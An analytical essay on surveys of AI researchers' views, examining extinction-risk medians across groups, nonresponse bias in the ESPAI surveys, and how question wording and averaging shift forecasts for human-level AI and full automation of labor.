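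MIRI staff made up 19% of those who named an employer in the first survey and 2% in the second, and their median was 70%. This difference can explain only part of the gap between the surveys, because the first survey's median was still 26% without MIRI staff and the people who named no employer. The rest could come from the other organizations on each list, the answer format, or respondents knowing that the person who ran the first survey was himself pessimistic. With so few respondents, some of it could also be chance.

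### Comparing the medians

The table shows the medians that people most often compare. For ESPAI, it uses the version of the extinction question that covers the next hundred years, whose time limit is closest to the others'.

| Group | When people answered | Number | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 89 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Part of a group of 80 experts | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
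| Existential-risk specialists in the same tournament | 2022 | Part of the same 80 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
| AI authors (ESPAI) | October 2023 | 655 | AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment within a hundred years | 5% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |

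Only the three tournament groups can be compared directly, since they forecast the same event in the same months. The specialists' median is more than twelve times the superforecasters', so the choice of group can make a large difference even when the wording is the same. The gap between 3% and 4.75% is weaker evidence because both groups were small. Individual answers also varied far more than the group medians. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of the tournament's answers ran from about one in a million to 37%.

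The outcome a survey asks about can affect the estimates nearly as much as the group it asks. The tournament also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. The AI experts' median was 12%, four times their figure for extinction, and the superforecasters' was 2.13%, between five and six times theirs. A difference in wording could therefore, in principle, produce the whole fivefold gap between ESPAI's authors and the safety leaders.

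The two questions do differ in ways that would raise the leaders' number. They were asked about disaster from any cause, so their 25% isn't strictly an estimate of AI risk at all. For a rough correction, one can borrow a figure from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, in which experts attributed about two-thirds of this century's global catastrophic risk to AI if the technology advances rapidly. Two-thirds of 25% is about 17%, still more than three times ESPAI's median. (People who work on AI risk would probably attribute more than two-thirds to AI, which would make the correction smaller.)

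The leaders' question also left out the word "severe", and some leaders had mild outcomes in mind. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and that of permanent disempowerment much higher, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another asked how much control most people have over their lives even now. The leaders also answered more than two years after ESPAI's respondents, and AI improved enormously in that time.

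Still, wording and timing probably don't explain the whole gap. The lowest answer from any of the 59 leaders was 5%, the same as ESPAI's median. At least three-quarters of the leaders gave 14% or more, whereas in 2023 between 38% and 51% of ESPAI's respondents, depending on the question, gave 10% or more. A looser question might raise most people's answers, but it would be surprising if it also removed nearly all the very low ones. The choice of whom to invite could easily leave out nearly everyone who thinks the risk is tiny.

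The choice of group also affects the stated risk because groups differ in when they expect AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts about AI catastrophes that kill 10% of the world's population, under both slow and rapid progress. Their forecasts imply about five times as much risk under rapid progress, and optimists and pessimists agreed that this is because society would have less time to adapt. Two groups could therefore agree about how dangerous each pace would be and still report very different overall risks, if one expects AGI in the 2030s and the other in the second half of the century. Among the safety leaders, earlier dates were only weakly correlated with higher risk (−0.25). This is little evidence against a link, because nearly all of them expected AGI soon, and a relationship is hard to detect when their dates vary so little.

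### A majority for slowing down

Survey results on policy depend on who is sampled at least as much as probability estimates do. Respondents to the 2023 ESPAI survey disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. If a majority of a similarly drawn sample now wanted to slow down, that would suggest that opinion in the field had changed, but the same majority among people recruited through AI safety networks would be unsurprising.

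This makes a result from late 2026 hard to interpret. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in Digital Journal on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Unlike ESPAI's 5%, this figure is a share of people. But "slowing or stopping" groups people who want a few extra months of testing before each release with people who want the work to end. Without the survey's sampling frame, response rate and exact question, the result can't support the article's suggestion that unease has spread well beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

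## Who answers and who does not

In October 2023, AI Impacts contacted 18,459 published AI researchers, and 15,681 of them answered no questions. The median estimate of a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes comes from the other 2,778. It may not hold for the whole list if people's opinions about AI were related to whether they answered.

### How silence becomes bias

Survey statisticians have a formula for the error. Let p be a person's chance of answering the survey, and let y be 1 if that person would give extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%, and 0 otherwise. The average of y over the whole list is then the true share of people at 5% or more. People with a higher p turn up more often among the respondents, so in a large survey the share among respondents is very nearly the average of p × y divided by the average of p. Subtracting the true share leaves

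bias = Cov(p, y) / p̄

where p̄ is the average chance of answering, which is roughly the response rate. Cov(p, y), the covariance, is the average of p × y minus the product of the two averages. It is positive if worried people answer more often, negative if they answer less often, and zero if answering has nothing to do with worry.

The response rate appears only in the denominator, so a low rate magnifies any existing covariance but does not create it. Bias can also be large when the response rate is fairly high. Suppose half of the people on a list are worried, and 80% of the worried answer but only 40% of the rest. The response rate is 60%, yet two-thirds of the respondents are worried. Rates of 20% and 10% would give the same result, because with two groups the bias depends only on the ratio between their rates. A very high response rate helps by limiting that ratio. If 90% of this list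 answered, the worried could be at most 1.25 times as likely to answer as the rest.

In the discussion under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a commenter called lilly pointed out that several leading medical journals require a response rate of at least 60% to publish a survey. That rule is sensible for editors who can't investigate every case, but a higher rate would be needed here. Without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, a survey with ESPAI's answers would need a response rate of about 87% to prove that a majority of the people on the list gave 5% or more.

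### How much selection the 5% can survive

Among respondents in 2023, 57.8% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Without more information about nonrespondents, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 9%, if no nonrespondent would have given at least 5%, to about 94%, if every nonrespondent would have.

It is more useful to calculate how much higher the response rate of worried researchers would have to be before the median for the full list could fall below 5%. Among respondents, 58% gave 5% or more and 42% gave less, a ratio of about 1.4 to 1. If the first group was about 1.4 times as likely to answer, the two groups are equally large on the full list, and any larger difference in response rates would put the median below 5%.

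If worried researchers were twice as likely to answer as the others, the true share of worried researchers would be about 41%. The formula gives the same result. With 41% of the list worried and an overall response rate of 15%, 21.3% of the worried and 10.7% of the others must have answered. The covariance is then 0.0257, and dividing it by the response rate of 0.15 gives a bias of 17 percentage points, which is the gap between 41% and the 58% observed among respondents.

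The table repeats the calculation for other ratios and for the 38% of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Each column's ratio compares people at or above that column's threshold with people below it.

| How likely the more worried were to answer, compared with the rest | True share giving at least 5% | True share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 73% | 55% |
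| Two-thirds as likely | 67% | 48% |
| Equally likely | 58% | 38% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 48% | 29% |
| Twice as likely | 41% | 23% |
| Three times as likely | 31% | 17% |

The median is therefore more fragile than the broader finding. Fairly mild selection would push it below 5%, and critics could then correctly say that the headline was wrong. But with the same selection, nearly half of the field would still give extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more. Selection would have to be far stronger to make such people rare. Even if they were three times as likely to answer as everyone else, they would still be almost a third of the list. The table also covers the opposite case, which critics mention less often. If the less worried were more willing to answer, the true median could be higher than 5%, though they would have to be about 1.6 times as willing for it to reach 10%.

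### Did the worried answer more often?

AI Impacts tried to keep recipients' opinions from affecting whether they took part. Its 2023 emails described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The emails did give some of the team's names and affiliations and link to earlier rounds, so a curious recipient could have discovered that the survey would ask about extinction. AI Impacts thinks few people did so, partly because the linked pages don't give extinction much prominence.

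In 2022, Grace also emailed small batches of researchers under different combinations of names and logos, including those of MIRI and of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which also studied existential risk. Every combination of logos, including none, had a response rate of 8% or 9% before reminders. This is mild evidence that the sender's reputation didn't matter much, though Grace was changing other parts of the email at the same time and doesn't call it a careful experiment. The logo could also change who responds without changing the response rate, if a MIRI logo attracts some worried people and puts off about as many skeptics. To check that, she would have to compare the answers given under each logo.

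Payment probably did more to weaken the link between opinion and participation. In a 2023 pilot, Grace and colleagues offered $50 to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50 for the survey, which they estimate took a median of 16 minutes. Payment may attract people with no interest in the future of AI, which can reduce selection by opinion. But $50 matters more to a doctoral student than to a well-paid engineer, so it can also increase selection by income.

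AI Impacts also notes that 95% of respondents reached the end of the survey, and argues that many would have quit at the questions about extinction if those questions drove people away. This is good evidence against skeptics starting the survey and then quitting, but weaker evidence against their never starting. Someone eight minutes into a survey that pays $50 has a reason to finish it even if the questions seem silly, but someone who hasn't opened the email doesn't.

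Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey but left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned human extinction. AI Impacts considers the possible bias small, and it probably is, since people abandon online forms for many reasons. Still, if all 492 would have put the risk below 5%, adding them to the respondents would cut the share at 5% or more from 58% to 49%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that a relatively small number of missing skeptics could lower the median.

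The completion argument doesn't apply to the previous round, in 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished. That year, 559 of the 738 respondents answered the question about the long-run outcomes of HLMI, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. Between the two rounds, the share giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Less worried people may have dropped out in 2022 and stayed in 2023, or opinion may have changed during a year of rapid progress and public argument. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a comment on Grace's post that nonresponse interferes less with comparisons between years than with the figures for any one year. This is true only if the same kinds of people fail to answer each time, which the large change in completion makes doubtful for 2022 and 2023.

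### Comparing respondents with the rest

Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women 66%. Authors with at least 1,000 citations answered at 69% of the average rate. AI Impacts gives a figure of 84% for people who took their first degree in Asia. The paper's abstract describes most groups as responding at similar rates, which seems generous given the figure for industry.

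None of these gaps matters much for the median. The median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 5% among respondents in industry, in academia and in each region the team compared. At least half of each group therefore gave 5% or more, and the same is true of any mix of those groups, so reweighting by employer or region can't bring the median below 5%. Correcting for Asia would, if anything, raise the estimate of risk, because respondents who had studied there gave a median of 10% on the separate extinction question.

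Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but made up only about a tenth of each sample. Weighting them properly would increase their share of the answers by about five points at most. Even if women were 20 points less likely than men to answer 5% or more, the overall share giving that answer would fall by only about one point.

Margaret Mitchell, who ignored her own invitation, suspected that busy, senior people are missing, and the citation figures support this. But of the respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance or more, slightly above the figure for all respondents. The share varied more with time in the field, from 54% among people with at least five years in their current field to 51% among those with at least ten and 48% among those with at least twenty. A survey made up entirely of veterans might therefore have had a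 median below 5%. Judging by the respondents, who had spent a median of five years in their area of AI, the invitation list was far from all veterans.

All such corrections assume that within each group, the people who answered think like the people who didn't. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), a survey of researchers' use of AI, states this assumption explicitly. It had data on the field, publications, citations, academic age and earlier engagement with AI of everyone contacted, and gave more weight to respondents of a type that rarely answered. This removes the bias only if, among people with the same record, the chance of answering doesn't depend on their opinions. Including earlier engagement with AI makes that more believable, because it is probably more closely related to opinions about AI than citation counts are. AI Impacts could do something similar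 by recording which authors on its list have published on AI safety.

Demographic checks can miss differences in attitude between people who answer a survey and people who don't. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) reports on people who were asked whether they would join a survey panel that combines humans with AI. Those who said they probably would had a more favorable attitude to AI than those who said they probably wouldn't, averaging 3.63 against 3.13, although the two groups didn't differ in education. These people were not AI researchers, knew what the panel was about, and were only stating an intention. But the result shows that attitudes to AI can affect who takes part, and that enthusiasts may be more likely to do so. If ESPAI's vague invitation also appealed mainly to people who are excited about AI progress, the bias could go either way, because many optimists in the survey also gave high probabilities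 to disaster.

### The people who had thought little about it

Some people who work on AI safety know about ESPAI and are eager to take it. A few have written to the team to check that colleagues had received an invitation. AI Impacts accepts that such people are probably overrepresented, but they can't have produced the headline result alone. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 7.6% said the same about the timing of HLMI. Even if everyone in the 10.3% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, 53% of the remaining respondents did too.

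In her best argument, Grace looks only at respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about those social impacts, which at most meant that the subject had come up in conversation a few times. People who have barely considered a danger are unlikely to spend fifteen minutes on a survey because of it, or to recognize the survey's authors. This restriction leaves out everyone with a strong interest and many with a moderate one, yet the median for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%.

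This is good evidence that activists did not inflate the number. It is weaker evidence against the opposite kind of selection, in which people who find the subject ridiculous don't respond. Many of them will have thought little about it for that reason, so the respondents who had "thought little" may be the more open-minded part of a larger group. Grace's result can't show whether that happened, because the others didn't answer.

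If people who can hardly remember thinking about smarter-than-human machines give the same median as everyone else, many of their answers may not reflect real opinions. Joshua Blake, another commenter on Grace's post, suspected that some respondents put 5% to mean "small chance, don't know". Christiano considered this a much bigger complication than nonresponse. He took the survey to show that typical machine-learning researchers, like most of the public, haven't thought seriously about AI's effects, but find a range of bad outcomes plausible when asked. If he is right, a survey that reaches more people with no stake in the question will collect more answers that aren't considered beliefs.

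The number could also come from a vague but stable impression that powerful technology can go badly wrong. The "thought little" result is consistent with both explanations.

### Why people refuse, and how much it could matter

Some refusals clearly depend on opinion. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) reports a survey that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 on when machines would reach human-level intelligence. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher famous for his criticism of AI, told them that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire" and that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. Worried that others felt the same, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 nonrespondents at random from two of the groups they surveyed and pressed them by personal email to reply. Of the three who did, two expected human-level machines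 earlier than both the mean and the median of their group, and the third gave a date between the median and the mean.

The recovered answers showed no sign of hidden skepticism, but there were only three of them. People who answer only after a personal email are also probably more like the original respondents than the 25 who still refused, and a skeptic like Dreyfus would have been among the last to answer.

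In 2024, AI Impacts added a link for people to explain why they didn't want to take part. Of the tens of thousands it had contacted, twelve used it. Two of them gave reasons connected with the effects of such research, including that it might help the case for slowing AI down and that long-term risks get attention at the expense of systemic problems. AI Impacts mentions that 10% of nonrespondents might decline because of their opinions, and it expects the effect to be small. If 10% of the 2023 nonrespondents had declined for this reason and all of them would have given less than 5%, while the rest resembled the respondents, the share giving 5% or more would be 53%. If the proportion were two in twelve, that share would be just under half. Twelve volunteers are far too few to choose between these figures, and not everyone who objects to the survey would give a low number.

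Christiano, replying to lilly, gave a more general reason to expect moderate selection. Roughly 40% of respondents had given extinction or similar outcomes at least a 10% chance. For the true figure to be only 20%, worried researchers would have to be about three times as likely to answer as the others, and he thought even a factor of two would be surprising. People answer or ignore an email for many reasons, such as free time, curiosity and money. He argued that if views on AI risk, which the invitation never mentioned, could double the chance of answering, many other loosely connected traits should have similarly large effects, which they can't all have. Response rates differed between demographic groups by a factor of around 1.5 at most, so he took that as a reasonable guess for the effect of opinion too, in either direction. The true figure might then be 30% or 50%.

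This guess seems about right, although the demographic gaps are only a rough guide to the gap in opinion, which nobody has measured. It also slightly weakens the headline, because a factor of 1.5 is above the 1.4 needed to push the median below 5%. Anyone who shares Christiano's view should therefore be unsure whether the typical researcher on the list would give 5% or more, but confident that at least a large minority would.

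### Lower response rates in other surveys

Dreksler and colleagues also sent a neutral invitation, which revealed only that their survey was related to AI. Their response rate was 6.2%, so the no-assumptions range for any result is even wider than ESPAI's. Of the 582 researchers who took part, 502 (86.3%) completed every part, compared with 91.2% of their US public sample. Researchers who think machine consciousness is a confused idea could have learned the survey's topic only after opening it, and some may then have left. Others may have run out of time.

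O'Donovan and colleagues invited many more people, but a smaller share answered. They collected 43,325 papers posted on the preprint repository arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, in four categories covering AI, machine learning, computer vision and language. These papers had 165,226 different authors. In June 2024 the team emailed a random sample of 99,516 of these authors, then sent two reminders and offered no payment. Respondents started 7,595 surveys and completed 5,318, and the team analyzed the 4,260 completed surveys whose respondents had ticked "yes" on the consent form.

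O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for their survey, counting everyone who started it. AI Impacts puts the same survey's rate at 4%, counting only the answers in the final analysis. Both calculations are correct, but it is fairer to compare the two groups' surveys at the same stage. About 18% of the people whom AI Impacts reached in 2023 opened its survey and 14% finished it, compared with 7.6% and 5.3% for O'Donovan and colleagues. Some of the gap may come from old addresses, since papers from 2020 were four years old when O'Donovan and colleagues ran their survey, and AI Impacts left failed addresses out of its calculation.

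The London survey is more prone to selection by interest because it didn't pay respondents, so people who didn't care about the subject had little reason to answer. Its authors expect some self-selection and say that people interested in such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly. The survey was also only in English. Among respondents who named a country, 11% worked in the UK and 8% in China, which probably reflects who answers an email from a London university more than where AI researchers work.

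The survey's size reduces sampling error to about 1.5 percentage points either way for a share near one half, but it does not reduce nonresponse bias. If worried people are twice as likely as others to answer, surveying ten times as many people would reduce the sampling error further but leave the same bias.

Even so, the team's finding that existential risk came up in only about 3.4% of answers about respondents' greatest worry would hold even with considerable selection in who responded. If people with that worry had been half as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share would still be less than 7%. The same degree of selection would move ESPAI's 58% by about 17 points. A low response rate makes findings near one half the least reliable, especially claims about what "most" researchers think.

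### Paying a few people much more

Grace's idea of paying some people much more than $50 is the best way to find out what nonrespondents think, and it would need only a random subsample. Suppose AI Impacts chose 1,000 people from its list at random and offered them $300 instead of $50. Because the choice was random, both groups should start with the same mix of opinions. Any difference in their answers, beyond sampling error, would then come from the additional people who responded because of the higher payment.

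If 40% of the 1,000 answered for $300, and 50% of those gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, the team could estimate how common that view was among people who answered only because of the higher payment. About 15% of the 1,000 would have answered for $50 anyway, and 57.8% of those would have given 5% or more. The share among the additional respondents is therefore (0.40 × 0.50 − 0.15 × 0.578) / 0.25, or about 45%. That would be good evidence that the usual survey disproportionately attracts worried researchers. If the additional respondents instead answered like the usual ones, large selection effects would be much less plausible. Paying 400 people $300 each would cost $120,000, only slightly more than the roughly $100,000 that AI Impacts says it spent on respondents in 2023.

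The 2023 pilot was a small version of this experiment, because it offered $50 to a randomly chosen group. But each group had only about 1,000 addresses, and the unpaid group later got the offer too, so the comparison would have to use only answers received before then.

It is unclear whether offering more money would raise the response rate. When lilly suggested offering 4,000 people $100 each, Grace replied that she had tried $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". Perhaps $100 is still too little for people with AI salaries, or perhaps a large sum from a stranger looks like a scam. A personal request from a colleague, or a version with only two or three questions, might persuade some of the people who don't respond to money. But someone who refuses on principle, as Dreyfus did, is unlikely to change his mind for $300, so any estimate of what people like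 him believe would still be a guess.

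## How wording and averaging change the expected date of human-level AI

AI Impacts randomly assigns its survey respondents to different versions of a question, so when two versions get very different answers, the difference must come from the question rather than from nonresponse.

In 2023, half the respondents gave the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and their combined answers put a 50% chance 17 years away. The other half gave the probability of HLMI by a given year, and their combined answers reached 50% only after 34 years. Grace and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. The widely cited date of 2047, 24 years after the survey, combines both groups' answers.

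The doubling is already there in the raw answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, listed the median response to each version in 2023:

| Milestone | Respondents who supplied the years | Respondents who supplied the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| FAOL | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

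Each version of the question may make some answers easier to give than others. To say when HLMI becomes 90% likely, a respondent has to imagine it arriving, and may then settle on a round number such as 50 years. A respondent who supplies probabilities can express doubt by typing 0%, and at least 15% of them did so for the ten-year question. Doubters in the other group had to type a very distant year instead, and some evidently did, because the mean answer for the 90% point was about 457,000 years. These answers don't show which version comes closer to what people believed.

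The table also shows that at least half of those who supplied years for HLMI thought it would be 90% likely within 50 years, while the median respondent who supplied probabilities for FAOL gave it a 10% chance over the same period. A journalist could honestly report either figure from this survey as the view of AI researchers on when machines will outdo people at everything.

### Every task or every occupation

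The question on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) refers to "every task", while the one on full automation of labor (FAOL) refers to "all occupations". The definitions are otherwise nearly the same, and both exclude work for which being human is an inherent advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

In 2023 the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later. The gap was 75 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022. Any gap in this direction is strange, because occupations consist of tasks. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. The survey put the two questions to different people, so no respondent had to notice the conflict.

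Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they mention two differences besides the definitions. One is that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". People answering about FAOL could allow for wars and collapses, which would make their dates later.

Suppose HLMI and FAOL are the same event, and that it never happens if science is disrupted. The combined forecasts gave HLMI slightly more than a 50% chance by 2051 and FAOL only 20%. To produce that gap, respondents would have to see about a 60% chance that something will derail science by 2051. That would be very surprising, and it fits badly with the forecasts for 2110, which were 80% and 50% and imply only about a 38% chance of disruption by then. The instruction may explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

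The other difference, what respondents had just been thinking about, seems a better explanation for the gap. Before they dated FAOL, they dated the automation of four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and of an occupation they had picked themselves as likely to be among the last automated. So they came to the FAOL question with a hard case in mind, and machines can't take over all occupations before they take over the hardest one. HLMI respondents had no such list, and may have read "every task" as something closer to "most tasks I can think of". If so, the FAOL answers are the more considered ones, which weakens the case for quoting the HLMI date of 2047.

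Respondents may also see a difference between tasks and occupations. In the comments on *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025), Connacher Murphy, who works on that panel, said people can reasonably dispute whether the two are equivalent. A "task" suggests something short with a clear end, while a surgeon's job includes weeks of judgment and handling complications. But HLMI covers every task, including long, messy ones, so this distinction explains the gap only if respondents overlooked part of the definition.

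Grace and colleagues also asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is closer to the 24 years forecast for HLMI than to the 93 forecast for FAOL. This supports the earlier date only weakly, because reaching human level in one area is a much smaller achievement than doing every task.

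AI Impacts could distinguish between these explanations fairly easily by asking one random group the FAOL question without the list of jobs before it, and another the HLMI question after the list. If the list causes the gap between the two dates, they should move closer together.

Most readers never learn of the problem because writers usually quote only one of the dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found that six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and the other 13 gave neither. AI Impacts had already done this when it announced the previous round in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, where it gave a combined forecast for HLMI and admitted to "biasedly" leaving out the answers about FAOL.

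### From three answers to one date

Each respondent's answers consist of three pairs of a year and a probability. The ESPAI team fits a gamma distribution, a standard curve with two adjustable numbers, to each person's pairs. It then takes the ordinary mean of all the curves' probabilities for each year, and the date at which this mean reaches 50% becomes the survey's single estimate.

Suppose three respondents give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 10, 20 and 200 years respectively, and each thinks that HLMI, if it hasn't arrived yet, has the same chance of arriving in each year. This produces the simplest kind of gamma curve. The second respondent, for example, would have answered 3 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 66 years for 90%.

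| Years from now | First respondent | Second respondent | Third respondent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 29% | 3% | 28% | 29% |
| 20 | 75% | 50% | 7% | 44% | 50% |
| 25 | 82% | 58% | 8% | 50% | 58% |
| 50 | 97% | 82% | 16% | 65% | 82% |
| 100 | 100% | 97% | 29% | 75% | 97% |

The median of the three dates is 20 years, but the mean curve reaches 50% between 25 and 26 years. Averaging the dates would give 77 years. If the third respondent had said 2,000 years instead of 200, the median would still be 20 and the mean curve would reach 50% at about 29, but the average date would rise to 677. This is why the team averages probabilities instead of years. In the real data, the mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years and the median was 20.

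The mean curve can also reach 50% before the median date. If the three respondents had said 5, 60 and 80 years, the median would be 60 years, but the mean curve would reach 50% after about 30. By then the first respondent would be almost certain, adding nearly 33 percentage points to the average.

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers to see how much each of these choices matters. The shape of the curve made very little difference. A gamma curve can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three, and for more than 15% of respondents the fit was extremely poor. One respondent thought an event 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The original method counts this as a small error because the two percentages are close, even though the odds rise from 9 to 1 to thousands to 1. Adamczewski tried a different measure of error, and then curves that pass through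 all three points. Neither changed the combined forecast much, presumably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

Replacing the mean with the median made more difference. The median forecast starts below the mean and later rises above it, so it concentrates the likely dates in a shorter period. The mean and median differ most for FAOL. Many respondents put the probability of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 near zero, and many others put it near 100%. An average of 50% in 2116 therefore reflects a division between two groups more than a shared expectation. HLMI answers also varied widely but were not so sharply split.

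Adamczewski prefers the median but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. The mean barely changes when a small probability is replaced by a tiny one. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the mean is 5.5%, and if the second person says 0.1% instead, it is still about 5%. The geometric mean of the odds would give 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. But that method doesn't work on these data, because a single answer of 0% makes the result zero, and many respondents gave 0% or 100%.

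The change that had the largest effect was combining the HLMI and FAOL answers, weighted equally, into one forecast for the automation of all tasks or occupations.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original method, FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both pooled, using medians | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

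The reanalysis gives 2110 for full automation of labor (FAOL) where Grace and colleagues give 2116, a difference too small to matter here. Adamczewski argues that one number will end up in the headlines whatever the authors do, so it should reflect both questions. A combined date would stop people from choosing the date they like. But the equal weights are arbitrary, and the combined date of 2073 would be wrong if one of the questions misled respondents. Grace and colleagues already pool the two answer formats, as Adamczewski points out, so they can't object to pooling in principle.

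Adamczewski recommends reporting that experts think full automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103, rather than giving a single year. The reanalysis also reports how much respondents differ. The middle half of them gave full automation by 2048 a chance between 1% and 60%. The narrow band that Grace and colleagues drew around their average curve shows how precisely they know the average, but a casual reader could easily mistake it for the range of opinion.

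Part of the spread comes from wording, since people who saw different versions of the question count as disagreeing. Adamczewski notes that a purist might therefore call expert opinion on the date "undefined or unstable", which seems right about the exact year. But researchers still have some expectations. Even the versions that produce the latest dates leave some chance of automation within a few decades, and few people who saw any version are sure it will happen within ten years.

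### Whether opinion really moved

A survey whose wording adds decades to forecasts can still measure how they change if it uses the same wording each time. If the format makes everyone's date ten years too late in both 2022 and 2023, subtracting one date from the other removes the error. This is the best argument for keeping ESPAI's questions the same despite their flaws.

In the fourteen months between the two rounds, the HLMI date moved from 2060 to 2047 and the FAOL date from 2164 to 2116. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that period. Grace and colleagues tested both shifts among respondents who supplied years, so the mix of formats can't have produced them. If opinion hadn't changed, a shift as large as HLMI's would occur by chance in about one in 10,000 surveys, and one as large as FAOL's in about one in 200.

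They also point out that even the later-leaning format in 2023 gave a shorter wait, 34 years, than the combined forecast of 2022, which was 37 years. The comparison is demanding because the 2022 figure includes the format that produces early dates. The two forecasts are still close. Allowing for the year between the surveys, they correspond to about 2057 and 2060.

The size of the shifts may overstate how much opinion changed. For the 32 shorter-term tasks that appeared in both rounds, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Long-range dates move more because the probability curves are so flat. The FAOL forecast climbs 30 percentage points between 2051 and 2110, or about half a point a year, so adding ten points to everyone's probabilities would make the 50% date about twenty years earlier. The 48-year drop could therefore come from a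 fairly moderate change in how likely people think automation is.

Expected dates have moved later as well as earlier between surveys. The date for full automation of labor (FAOL) went from 2136 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in 2022, then fell to 2116 in 2023. Respondents in the later rounds gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey. Most of the evidence suggests that researchers became more impressed with AI between 2022 and 2023, but there was no steady trend before 2022.

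The 2024 round should show whether the shift continued. AI Impacts announces its results under the title "Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The title indicates that expected dates moved earlier, but the announcement gives no year for HLMI or FAOL, so readers can't tell from it how large the change was.

The 2024 results were also slow to appear. On 31 October 2025, at least ten months after the last respondent could have answered, AI Impacts still described them as "coming soon". The team had released the 2023 findings within about four months. A long delay matters more for timelines than for most subjects, because the expected date moved by almost a year for every month between the previous two surveys. By the time readers see the 2024 figures, the answers predate much of the progress those readers have in mind.

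### A vote share reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute made a different kind of mistake in the first report from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute had described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. The report and the institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, said that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%.

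But the question asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The answers were therefore predicted vote shares. As Bouchard pointed out, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

Suppose a panelist is certain that progress will be moderate but expects colleagues to disagree about the label, with 20% choosing slow, 60% moderate and 20% rapid. Under the institute's reading, this forecast means a 20% chance of rapid progress, which the panelist thinks won't happen. The reading does work in the special case where either everyone or no one will choose "rapid", since someone who sees a 23% chance that everyone will expects an average share of 23%. But panels are rarely unanimous, especially about how fast AI is moving.

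Murphy at first defended the use of probabilities. The institute had asked about the panel's later verdict because a vote gives a definite result, which lets the institute reward accurate forecasters even when the underlying event is vague. That is a good reason to ask the question, but the answer still isn't the probability of rapid progress. By 2 December 2025, after further argument from the commenter titotal, the institute had corrected both the report and the launch post. The corrected report keeps the 23% figure but describes it as the share of panelists the average expert thinks will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match, rather than as the probability of rapid progress.

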